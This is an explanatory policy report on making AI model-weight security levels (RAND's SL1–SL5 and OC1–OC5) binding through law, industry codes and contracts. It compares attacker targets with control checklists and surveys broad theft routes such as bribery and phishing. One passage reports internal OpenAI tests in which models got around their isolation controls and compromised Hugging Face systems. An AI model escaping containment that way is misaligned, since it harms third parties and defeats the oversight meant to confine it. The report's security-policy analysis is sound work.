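# Writing Security Levels for AI Model Weights into Law and Industry Standards

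## Model weights, security levels and what it means to make a level binding

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, known as weights or, in EU legal texts, model parameters. Training adjusts these numbers over long runs of computation until the model gives useful output. After that, the model computes every answer from the user's input and the same stored numbers, so anyone who copies the file can run the model. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, therefore keep their files secret unless they decide to publish them.

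At first, each company's own security team decided how well to guard its model weights. The US research organisation RAND (2024) then proposed a common scale of five security levels, from one that stops hobbyists to one that might stop the most capable states. Lawmakers, standards bodies and developers have since looked for ways to turn levels like these into shared or binding requirements. Some of those pushing for this think companies should not be making the choice at all. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

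### Why theft of the file gives away the model

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and five co-authors, introduced the scale. It concentrates on weights because they are the product of all the computing power, data and engineering know-how that go into a model. Training GPT-4 took an estimated thousands of processor-years, and the report cites reported training costs of $78 million for that model and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival would need all of those inputs again to rebuild such a model without its weights. Someone who stole the weights would need only the model's architecture (the layout of its network) and the computing power to run it, which the report estimates costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

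In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND sequel about protecting research know-how, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, although it can then improve one model after another. A weight file, by contrast, gives its holder "immediate, deployable capability". The holder can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further for other purposes), which can remove refusals the model has learned. The developer can't monitor how a stolen copy is used or cut off the user by closing an account, because those controls run on the developer's own servers.

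A developer cannot take back stolen weights. Copying leaves the original where it was, so the developer may not even notice the theft. RAND observes that most advanced persistent threats, the skilled and patient intruders that include state hackers, go undiscovered for years. A company can reset a stolen password, but stolen weights keep working on any suitable machine, and each holder can make more copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A leak has the same effect. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. A fine might punish a careless developer, but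 the weights would still be out, so a rule on weight security has to prevent the theft.

The size of model weights helps the defender. Frontier models run to terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to spot or block than a few pages of design notes. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it, but few people need to read the raw weights because most work with a model goes through software that sends it inputs and returns outputs. A rule can therefore cover a fairly well-defined object, held in places that a developer can list. Models with published weights fall outside the problem, since guarding one copy of a public file would not stop people from getting another.

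### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them employees of frontier AI companies, and searched for documented attacks. They identified 38 distinct ways to get at model weights, which they call attack vectors. Many are routine, such as exploiting unpatched software, cracking passwords or tricking an employee into giving up credentials. Others involve no hacking in the usual sense, such as paying a bribe, planting a job candidate or staging an armed break-in. A few go through the AI system itself, for instance by training a copycat model on its answers. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 on real systems. A single open route is usually enough, so a company with excellent network security can still lose its weights through a bribe.

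Few attackers can manage all 38 attack vectors. *Securing AI Model Weights* therefore sorts attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. These resources define each class, and the class names are only illustrations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions in 2026.

| Class | Resources behind one operation | An attacker of this class | Level that should stop it |
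|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, own hacking tools | A professional hacker working alone | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | A world-renowned criminal hacking group | SL3 |
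| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers such as intercepting communications | A foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state powers | A leading state pursuing one of its few top priorities | SL5 |

OC3 includes both disgruntled researchers and crime syndicates, which have little in common. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. SL2, one step down, does not cover insiders at all, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The next boundary, between OC3 and OC4, separates most criminals from most states. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably out of reach below it and feasible above it, and the top cyber powers can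 each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year.

A security level (SL) is the protection that would stop the attacker class with the same number. The level of assurance required is weaker towards the top of the scale. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateur attempts, and an SL4 system can likely thwart *most* standard operations by leading institutions. For SL5, RAND asks for a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations, so a contract that copied this wording would require only a plausible claim of protection.

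Each level has a benchmark, which lists the controls (specific protective measures) that the authors judged to be the minimum. Experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker against an ordinary technology company with SL1 defences. The authors then placed the controls against each vector in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that vector. They adjusted the lists after further rounds of expert comment, so the lists reflect judgement as well as the scores.

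The benchmarks are cumulative. SL1 includes multifactor authentication and a log of who had access. SL2 confines the weights to servers, with no copies on staff laptops, and requires outside reviewers. At SL3, authorised staff can access the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the system needs two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and hardware that limits the rate at which data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers and, except for production use, a completely isolated network. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. There is now a draft standard intended to specify the SL5 controls in full.

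So each label has two meanings. "SL3" can mean that a system withstands OC3 attackers or that it has everything on the SL3 list. A developer might complete the list and still lose its weights to a method that none of the experts foresaw, or it might withstand the attackers with a design that departs from the list. The clause "developers shall meet SL3" does not specify which meaning applies.

RAND did not write the levels for such a clause. It calls the benchmarks preliminary and says they "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and that the levels are "not meant to be used as a standard". This is partly because judging whether a real system conforms is difficult and often controversial, since so much depends on the particular system. The experts also agreed less about the higher levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about details of SL3. On the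 top two levels, some thought the SL3 list would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gave the same caution about their own levels in 2026. Still, RAND wanted policymakers to use the vocabulary. The report's stated aim is a shared understanding of how security measures translate into actual security, which RAND expected governments might need for regulation as well as for voluntary commitments.

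### What a rule has to add

The levels don't specify which developers and models need which level, who checks compliance, or what happens when a developer falls short. Making a level binding means settling those questions. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, compares AI with nuclear facilities, which regulators sort into hazard categories, each with required safeguards. AI has no agreed equivalent, and the proposal would have government agencies set hazard levels and the safeguards for each.

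Rules can address the same threat, such as an employee who copies the weights, by requiring different things. Under a disclosure requirement, the developer must publish how it guards against this threat, and a candid account of weak defences would comply. Under a process requirement, the developer must regularly assess the insider risk, test its defences and record what it decides, whatever the decision is. A control checklist specifies the measures, such as having two people approve every sensitive access. A result requirement specifies the outcome, in this case that the system withstands the employee, and leaves the means to the developer. If the result is defined by a class of attacker the system must withstand, it is an attacker-capability target, and RAND's definitions could serve as such targets with little change. Results are the hardest to check, since a year without a known theft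 may only mean that nobody noticed one.

Rules also differ in what makes them binding. A company that breaks a voluntary pledge loses little more than reputation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 is such a pledge. According to RAND, policies of this kind often set their levels by the threat actors a model must withstand, so Anthropic's comes closest of these examples to a result requirement. An industry certificate has force when customers insist on it. A certificate for ISA/IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, would attest mainly to a list of controls. A contract condition binds anyone who wants the contract. The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, for example, holds contractors to a list of controls, though its purpose is to protect the government's information rather than AI weights.

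A code tied to a law is formally optional, but a company that declines to follow it must show in some other way that it obeys the law. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), is one such code. Its signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their protections work, which is a process requirement. The code also includes controls and a result that each developer defines for itself. A statute binds everyone within its scope; California's frontier AI law, for example, mainly requires disclosure.

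A legally binding rule can therefore be less strict than an unenforceable pledge. For example, a statute may require a company to publish only a few vague paragraphs, while a company may voluntarily pledge to secure its model weights against criminal syndicates.

### The rules in December 2026

On the public record, no rule now in force appears to require frontier developers to reach a named level of weight security. The EU code comes closest. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety and security chapter the clearest articulation to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code requires developers to specify the threat actors they mean to stop and to apply particular controls, including a register of every device and location that holds model parameters.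 But developers choose which threat actors to specify, and they may demonstrate compliance by means other than the code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the European Commission. California and New York rely on a frontier AI framework, a public document in which the developer describes how it manages catastrophic risk, including weight security. The Illinois act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes it as a duty to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, and specifies no security level. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but the framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News'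 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Whether it sets any level for weight security is not publicly known.

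## Deciding whether one standard should bind all frontier developers

Frontier developers have good reason to guard their weights, because a thief could undercut the business they spent so much to build. Someone drafting a rule therefore has to explain why the companies' own judgement isn't enough and why the same requirement should apply to all of them. The usual arguments are that theft harms outsiders, that developers compete with one another, and that thieves can pick the easiest target. One of these arguments can hold where another fails.

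### Harm to people outside the company

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's essay for the US think tank IFP, argues that AI companies would bear only a fraction of the harm if someone compromised their systems, so they spend less on security than society would want. Economists call harm that one party's decision imposes on others an externality. Nevo, who also led the RAND report, gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor (a hidden way in) for use in a future war, which wouldn't affect the developer's profits until the war came.

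That example concerns tampering. Theft is a harder case for the argument because it does hurt the developer, which may have to compete with its own model. The developer may still spend too little on security, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a security measure costs $300 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%. A theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. On average, the measure saves the company $80 million a year, so the company won't buy it, although it would save outsiders $800 million. If a theft would cost the company $10 billion, the measure would save it $400 million a year and no rule would be needed. The argument therefore depends on how the losses are divided, which Nevo doesn't estimate. It is most convincing for models that could help someone build a weapon, because most of the victims would have no connection to the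 company.

A failure to contain one developer's models has already harmed another company, though not through stolen weights. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests in which the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concludes that the whole industry needs stronger security standards, and wants governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control.

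An externality justifies some correction, which could be a security standard or liability, where courts make careless developers pay for the damage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as wanting regulation in addition to liability, and agrees that liability alone is not enough. Stolen weights are especially hard for courts to handle because a victim would have to show that the attacker used that particular stolen model, and the damage from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns.

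Another possible correction is public funding, which is Nevo's main proposal. Over two to three years, US agencies would develop the hardware, software, staff vetting and buildings that SL5 requires. The government would own the full-scale data centres, which would need tens of billions of dollars. The aim is to let the country raise security quickly if AI became critical to national security, without having to deploy every tool now, which Nevo calls optionality. Nevo leaves open whether companies would eventually adopt the tools because of a legal requirement, in return for incentives or by choice.

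### The cost of going first

Nevo also argues that a company that invests heavily in security while other market leaders don't will be at a disadvantage. Strict security costs money, and it slows research because staff can no longer handle the weights freely. Google DeepMind names "substantial innovation costs" as a drawback of the higher security levels. Neither Nevo nor Google DeepMind puts a figure on the loss.

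Developers sometimes take on such burdens alone. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can also lead its rivals to act more responsibly, which he calls a race to the top. When recruits turn down other companies because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell those companies why, and the companies then usually take more interest in the practice.

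Neither point applies easily to weight security. A developer can pause a release and still have the weights on its servers, where someone could steal them. Recruits can't easily compare companies' confidential defences the way they can compare published safety research. Amodei also accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom.

Anthropic's own promises are a better test. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures, regardless of what other developers did. It withdrew that unconditional promise in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company reasoned that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise Anthropic might fall behind.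 Anthropic made SL4 a recommendation to the industry and dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place.

This fits Nevo's prediction, with some reservations. A company benefits from looser promises, so its explanation for them is not impartial. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while poorly protected rivals continue, had not yet occurred. GovAI points out that Anthropic didn't lower any existing protection. So there is fair evidence that competition discourages companies from promising the higher security levels, but much less evidence that it makes them weaken their existing security.

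### What developers would do alone

The two most detailed company policies use RAND's levels and separate what a developer should do from what it will promise to do on its own. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) recommends a minimum level for the whole field at each threshold of model capability. It adds its own level, SL2+, which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. Nevo had criticised an earlier version, which went no higher than SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the company's plans in one column and its recommendations to the industry in another.

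| What the model can do | Google DeepMind's recommendation for the field | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry | Anthropic's plan for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with modest skills or resources to make chemical or biological weapons | SL2+ | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve its present protections, known as ASL-3 |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | No separate level | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use |
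| Greatly speed up AI research | SL3 | Roughly SL4 | Ambitious security research, and logs of all critical development work that AI searches for threats |
| Take over the work of AI researchers entirely | SL4 | Roughly SL4 | The same as in the row above |

The companies define these thresholds differently, so the rows match only approximately. Even so, Anthropic's plan for itself contains no RAND level. Since May 2025, its ASL-3 security standard has also excluded sophisticated or state-compromised insiders from the threats it covers. Foreign intelligence agencies, which SL4 is meant to defend against, can recruit such insiders.

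Google DeepMind also doesn't want to act alone. It stresses that the whole field must adopt SL4, and expects its recommended levels to be "of limited social utility" otherwise. But the company may accept a model's security as adequate, even if it falls below those levels, when it matches or exceeds what others apply to models with similar capabilities. If every developer reasoned this way, each could use the others' security to justify its own, and none would have to improve. The company does say that its security may commonly exceed the recommended minimum. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed SL2+ but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

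Anthropic has gone a little further and made some promises that depend on its competitors. They apply to models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, it would match their overall protection and delay its own work until it had done so. If it were clearly in the lead, it would also delay until it could make such a case itself. These promises are hard to trigger because a company seldom has good evidence about its rivals' defences, and Anthropic expects to often lack this information. A common rule with outside checks could supply some of that evidence. Developers could also try to agree on a security level among themselves, within the limits of antitrust law.

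### A thief needs only one copy

The remaining argument is that if several developers hold comparable models, a thief needs the weights of only one. Suppose there are five such developers, and each has an independent 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. All figures in this example are invented. The chance that no weights are stolen that year is 0.95^5, or 77.4%, so the chance of at least one theft is 22.6%. The table shows how that chance changes as developers cut their own risk to 1%. Its last column assumes an attacker who instead picks the least protected developer and makes a single attempt.

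| Developers that cut their risk from 5% to 1% | At least one theft, if the risks are independent | Theft by one attacker who picks the easiest target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 5% |
| One | 19.4% | 5% |
| Four | 8.7% | 5% |
| All five | 4.9% | 1% |

If the risks are independent, each developer that improves its security reduces the total risk of theft by about the same amount, from 3.3 percentage points for the first to 3.8 for the fifth. The popular claim that security is worthless unless everyone has it is therefore wrong in this case. But no company can do much alone. Even if one developer had perfect security, there would be an 18.5% chance that someone steals weights from at least one of the other four.

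The claim does hold for the attacker in the last column. Four developers could spend heavily and achieve nothing, because that attacker could still target the fifth. Real attackers probably fall somewhere between the two columns, and even a little switching between targets can cancel one developer's effort. Suppose one developer cuts its risk to 1% and the attackers it turns away try elsewhere, raising the risk at each of the other four from 5% to 6%. The chance of at least one theft is then 22.7%, slightly higher than before anyone improved.

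Developers may also share a weakness, such as the same flawed software. In the extreme case, a flaw exposes either all five developers or none. The yearly chance of at least one theft would then be only 5%, lower than if the risks were independent, but all five developers would lose their weights in the same year. A single developer that removed the flaw would protect itself but leave the 5% unchanged, because the other four would still be exposed. Acting alone is therefore less useful than it would be if the risks were independent.

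This argument for a common standard is weaker when developers' models differ in capability. If one model is far ahead, only its theft gives an attacker something new, and its developer can cut that risk from 5% to 1% by itself. The security of the other four developers hardly matters until they catch up. So the argument supports a common standard for developers with comparable models, which may be a smaller group than all frontier developers.

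### Objections to a common standard

A small company may not be able to afford a security programme designed for a large one. Anthropic wants any regime to try to spare smaller developers. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), written for US lawmakers, proposes rules that would cover only developers whose models are trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and who also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. According to a commentary on the legal site Lawfare, startups dispute that revenue thresholds of this kind free them from higher compliance costs.

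Exempting small developers has a drawback too, because a developer's revenue doesn't matter to a thief. If the smallest of the five invented developers were exempt and its risk stayed at 5%, the total risk would be 8.7% instead of 4.9%. An exemption adds little risk while small firms have weaker models, which is probably true as long as the best models need enormous training runs. Anthropic expects that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capability may eventually make more sense. A small firm that reached the frontier would need the same protection as a large one, perhaps with public help to pay for it.

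Rules can also become outdated faster than legislatures can revise them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, a pace few legislatures could match. Earlier versions listed specific controls for each level, but the company now finds such lists too rigid for future models. The usual approach is to put the aim in the law and leave the details to something easier to change. Anthropic wants a government agency to review at least once a year which developers the law covers, and to be able to update the guidance. OpenAI also favours agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening the rules as capabilities grow. This approach is reasonable, but it moves much of the decision from the legislature to the agency.

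A common standard could also lead every developer to install the same design, so that one flaw would expose every developer's model. In the invented example, if the common design cut each developer's separate risk to 1% but added a 2% yearly chance of a flaw that exposes everyone, the chance of at least one theft would be 6.8%, still far below the original 22.6%. The yearly chance of a shared flaw would have to reach almost 19% to cancel the benefit. But thieves would be far more likely to take all five models in the same year. Regulators can reduce this danger by requiring a result and letting developers reach it with different designs. Rules that name products or exact configurations increase it.

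The strongest objection to one standard for all developers is that guarding a closed model does little good if anyone can already download a model with the same dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind says that higher security has limited marginal benefit for a model whose capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker protection. The EU code exempts weaker models on similar grounds. But a new model that can do more than published ones is still worth guarding, at least until someone publishes an equivalent, because the delay gives others time to prepare defences. It is difficult to decide when two models are equivalent, and a developer that wants to save money on security shouldn't be the only judge.

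A national rule doesn't reach developers abroad. If one of the five developers were foreign and stayed at 5%, a domestic rule would still bring the total risk down to 8.7%, which is nearly four-fifths of the possible reduction. Against an attacker who always chooses the easiest target, it would achieve nothing. Foreign security is therefore a real gap, but domestic weights still need protection because some attackers will want a particular company's model or have better access to it. Anthropic would base the required protection on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime, and would not have developers inside such a regime treat each other as threats. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards. A wider regime might therefore allow somewhat lower security, if its members could trust one another to comply.

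### One fixed level or a rising scale

A common standard can set one level for every covered model, or it can require more as models become more dangerous. A fixed level is simpler because everyone knows the requirement in advance and nobody has to argue about what a model can do. But lawmakers would have to choose between a level that is too weak for the most dangerous models and one that is needlessly expensive for the rest. Requiring SL5 for every frontier model would be unworkable if, as RAND judged in 2024, nobody could yet achieve it.

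Most proposals therefore set stricter requirements for more dangerous models. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) would leave low-risk models unregulated. Intermediate-risk models would require transparency, safety evaluations and secrecy for sensitive assets such as weights, and the highest-risk models would need government-audited data centres and staff with federal clearance. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would give agencies six months to publish a hazard scale that also draws on the US biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic proposes a legal duty to run a security programme "scaled to the consequences of compromise", without naming any security level.

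Developers can agree that security should rise with a model's capabilities and still disagree about which level each capability requires. Google DeepMind recommends only SL2+ for models that greatly help with cyberattacks, although it recognises that well-resourced states might want to steal them. It argues that automated defences could limit the damage and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. For models that speed up AI research, it recommends only SL3, because it expects the speed-up to come from building the models into a company's working methods, and a thief who took the weights wouldn't get those methods. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for a similar threshold. A common rule would have to settle such differences, or each developer would go on choosing its own scale.

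The other weakness is timing. A model can cross a threshold within months, but Arnold points out that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build. If a rule required stronger security only after a model was proven dangerous, the model's weights would be poorly guarded for much of that time. Developers would need to start work on the next security level once they expect to cross a threshold, so the rule must rely on forecasts.

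Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how contentious that could be. The company counts it as crossed if, among other conditions, AI is plausibly doubling the pace of progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic reported in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that saw the unredacted report, calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97. It thought the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The public can't see enough of the forecasts to check that decision.

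At this threshold Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for the industry, but the declaration doesn't oblige Anthropic or anyone else to reach it. If a binding rule had used the same scale, the difference between 1.97 and 2 would have been very expensive, giving the developer a strong reason to report the lower number. Such a rule would be better if it gave the final decision on thresholds to someone outside the company and required the same security level of every developer whose models have crossed them.

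## Choosing between an attacker to withstand and a list of controls

A rule that gives several developers the same security level has to define what that level requires. It can specify how capable an attacker developers must withstand and let them choose their defences, or it can prescribe the defences in a checklist.

Regulators have faced the same choice over pollution, buildings and medicine bottles. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) examines performance-based rules, which require an outcome and let companies decide how to reach it. A requirement to withstand a given type of attacker is one such rule. A list of controls is what Coglianese elsewhere calls a prescriptive rule, because it commands particular actions. A third approach, management-based regulation, requires companies to plan for the problem themselves, for example by assessing insider risk every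 year. According to *Management-Based Regulation*, this approach seems to have arisen independently in fields such as food safety and environmental protection.

### A result that nobody can observe

Performance-based rules are popular because companies can look for the cheapest way to comply. An emissions limit, for instance, doesn't prescribe a particular filter. For model weights, a target also stays valid when attackers change their techniques. If someone finds a way around a common login system, a developer under a target has to respond, while one under a checklist could keep the broken system until the regulator revised the list.

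The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) encountered the drawbacks of detailed lists with its 2021 emergency cybersecurity rules for pipelines. According to Data Protection Report's *TSA transitions to results based approach in revised pipeline cybersecurity directive* (2022), pipeline companies complained that many of the requirements were unworkable for their systems. Companies have an interest in saying so, but the agency rewrote the rules in July 2022. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA, described the new version as more performance-based and less prescriptive.

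But a regulator can enforce a target only if it can tell whether a company has met it. Coglianese warns that performance-based rules can work poorly when nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor the performance, and notes that there is little empirical research on how well they work. Car emissions are fairly easy to measure, yet Volkswagen evaded US limits for seven years, according to The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017). The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* recounts how performance-based building rules in New Zealand contributed to a crisis of up to nearly 90,000 leaky and mouldy buildings. Theft of model weights can be harder to detect than a leaking wall, which becomes visible in time, because a developer may never learn that someone copied its weights.

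If a regulator hired testers to break into a system and they failed, the regulator would learn only that the system had withstood an attacker much weaker than OC4. An OC4 operation can involve 100 specialists for a year, or about 5,200 person-weeks. Ten testers working for four weeks would put in 40 person-weeks, less than 1% of that, and they would have no state powers to intercept communications.

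Testing is more informative at the lower levels. An OC2 operation involves one capable person with several weeks and up to $10,000, so a regulator could afford to reproduce it many times. Even an OC3 operation, at up to $1 million, costs little compared with training a frontier model. A failed attack doesn't rule out routes the testers didn't try, but up to about SL3 the testers can match the attacker's resources. From SL4 upwards, the regulator mostly has to judge the developer's argument that its system is secure.

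A target also leaves less freedom in how to comply at the top of the scale. The US Office of Management and Budget considers it misleading to call a rule a performance standard if there is only one feasible way to meet it, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*. If complete isolation from outside networks were the only way to stop an OC5 operation, an OC5 target would in effect require that isolation, but less clearly than a rule that named it.

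Targets can also be too narrow. The Regulatory Review reports that US regulators once required medicine containers that children couldn't open, but many adults also found them hard to open and left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Researchers who find a secure server too slow might similarly keep an extra copy of the weights somewhere more convenient, so a target should cover every copy.

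### What checklists achieve

Auditors can check most of a list of controls directly. They can see whether a company encrypts its stored weights, and two auditors will usually agree. It is harder to tell whether a company that passes is secure. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examined three US standards, for federal tax information, card payments and the electric grid. It assumed that an organisation complied perfectly and looked for what could still go wrong.

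The six researchers found 148 problems in the standards. Four experts who had worked with the standards reviewed 49 of these, confirmed 36, called ten plausible and rejected three. The researchers had favoured serious problems when choosing the 49, so the confirmation rate may differ for the rest. They also counted flaws in the texts, not breaches, so the study can't show whether the standards improve security overall.

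Several of these flaws could recur in a list of controls for model weights. The tax standard still required staff to change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down near their desks. It also required an inventory of devices but not a check against the devices that should be there, so an intruder's machine could be listed as legitimate. The EU code's required register of every place that holds weights could fail in the same way.

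Other gaps appear when an attacker can combine weaknesses. The card standard covers only the part of the network that holds card data. A company with no security elsewhere could pass, and an attacker could break into a neighbouring system and work inwards. A list of controls for weight servers would have the same gap if it ignored their administrators' laptops.

Companies may also comply mainly to pass the audit. Stevens and colleagues note that many organisations carry out the required measures only when an inspection is near. Auditors certified the US retailer Target as compliant with the card standard in September 2013, two months before it suffered a large data breach. Preparing for one tax-data audit occupied the compliance team and several technicians in New York City's cybersecurity office for about four months.

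The evidence on actual breaches is mixed. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviews 18 studies, 11 of them from industry, that compared organisations' security measures with real incidents or losses. The best predictors of fewer incidents were having few entry points exposed to attackers and installing security updates quickly. Results varied widely for multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. It cut the risk of compromise by 99% for individual Microsoft accounts, but it had the weakest effect of the 11 controls that the insurance broker Marsh compared with companies' insurance claims. Companies that used it were 1.44 times less likely to make a claim, while companies that had hardened their systems, for instance by closing unneeded entry points, were 5.58 times less likely.

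The review suggests that companies may apply multifactor authentication inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. It concludes that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has the control, and that laws mandating specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. The conclusion about laws goes further than the data support. The review also reports a survey in which six simple measures, including prompt updates and encryption, were associated with a fall in the share of organisations attacked from 80% to 42%. The survey relied on the organisations' own answers, but it gives little reason to think that lists of controls are useless.

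Supporters of checklists can also point to Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic controls. Certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim, according to the NCSC, the UK's cybersecurity agency. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies the certificate. Fewer than 1% of eligible organisations were certified, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Those that volunteer are probably already more careful, so the certificate may account for much less than the full 92% difference.

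Selection can also make security measures look less effective than they are, because organisations that attract more attacks may buy more protection. This may explain the research Roddel (2018) describes in *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows*, in which hospitals that used more security systems did not have fewer breaches. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK*, show that simple statistical comparisons of security and harm can give spurious results for similar reasons.

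In *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, Kwon and Johnson (2013) studied 243 hospitals and found that compliance significantly improved actual security where security operations were immature, but had no effect where they were mature. The same pattern is plausible for AI companies, because a list can make a careless organisation do the basics, which a careful one has usually done already. In *Above and Beyond*, Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) describe organisations that add their own measures to fill the gaps in compliance programmes.

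So a checklist makes sense as a minimum, especially for a young company that has just reached the frontier. But most of this evidence concerns ordinary crime, and none of it shows that completing a list would stop a foreign intelligence agency.

### One duty written three ways

Suppose a developer keeps its weights on servers in a data centre, and some engineers connect to those servers from elsewhere. A lawmaker wants to stop thieves from using these connections. The three clauses below are invented. The first is a target:

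> A developer shall protect stored weights so that an OC3 attacker would be unlikely to obtain them through remote access.

The developer would have to work out how such an attacker might get in. OC3 includes criminal groups, which could steal an engineer's password or take over a laptop, and insiders, who can already log in. The developer might build a narrow gateway that can't transmit large files, or end remote access. An auditor could read the developer's analysis and hire a team with a comparable budget to attack the system, though testing whether an engineer would take a bribe is much harder. A developer that wanted to comply without adding security could write an analysis in which attackers try only the routes it has already blocked. It could also give its testers only two weeks and forbid them to touch employees' laptops.

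The second clause is a checklist:

> A developer shall require multifactor authentication for every remote session that can reach stored weights, route each session through a virtual private network, log every session, and review the list of authorised users every 90 days.

A virtual private network (VPN) is an encrypted connection into a company's internal network. The developer would buy or configure the products, and an auditor could check the settings, a sample of logs and the dates of the reviews within days. But the developer could meet all four requirements and gain very little security. It could send login codes by text message, which *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* reports is less effective than using a dedicated app. It could choose a poor VPN product. In one study in that review, organisations with exposed devices from one VPN provider were three times as likely to file an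 insurance claim, although this doesn't prove that the product was to blame. Nobody would have to read the logs, and a manager could approve the same list of users every 90 days.

This clause would leave a gap even for a conscientious developer, because all four measures concern who connects and none limits what that person can do afterwards. An engineer with a valid login, or a thief who had taken over the engineer's laptop, could copy the whole file, and the log would record the theft but not prevent it.

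The third clause is a hybrid, which fixes the objective and adds a default measure:

> A developer shall protect stored weights so that an OC3 attacker would be unlikely to obtain them through remote access. Remote users shall reach the weights only through software that cannot export them, unless the developer first shows the regulator that another measure protects them at least as well.

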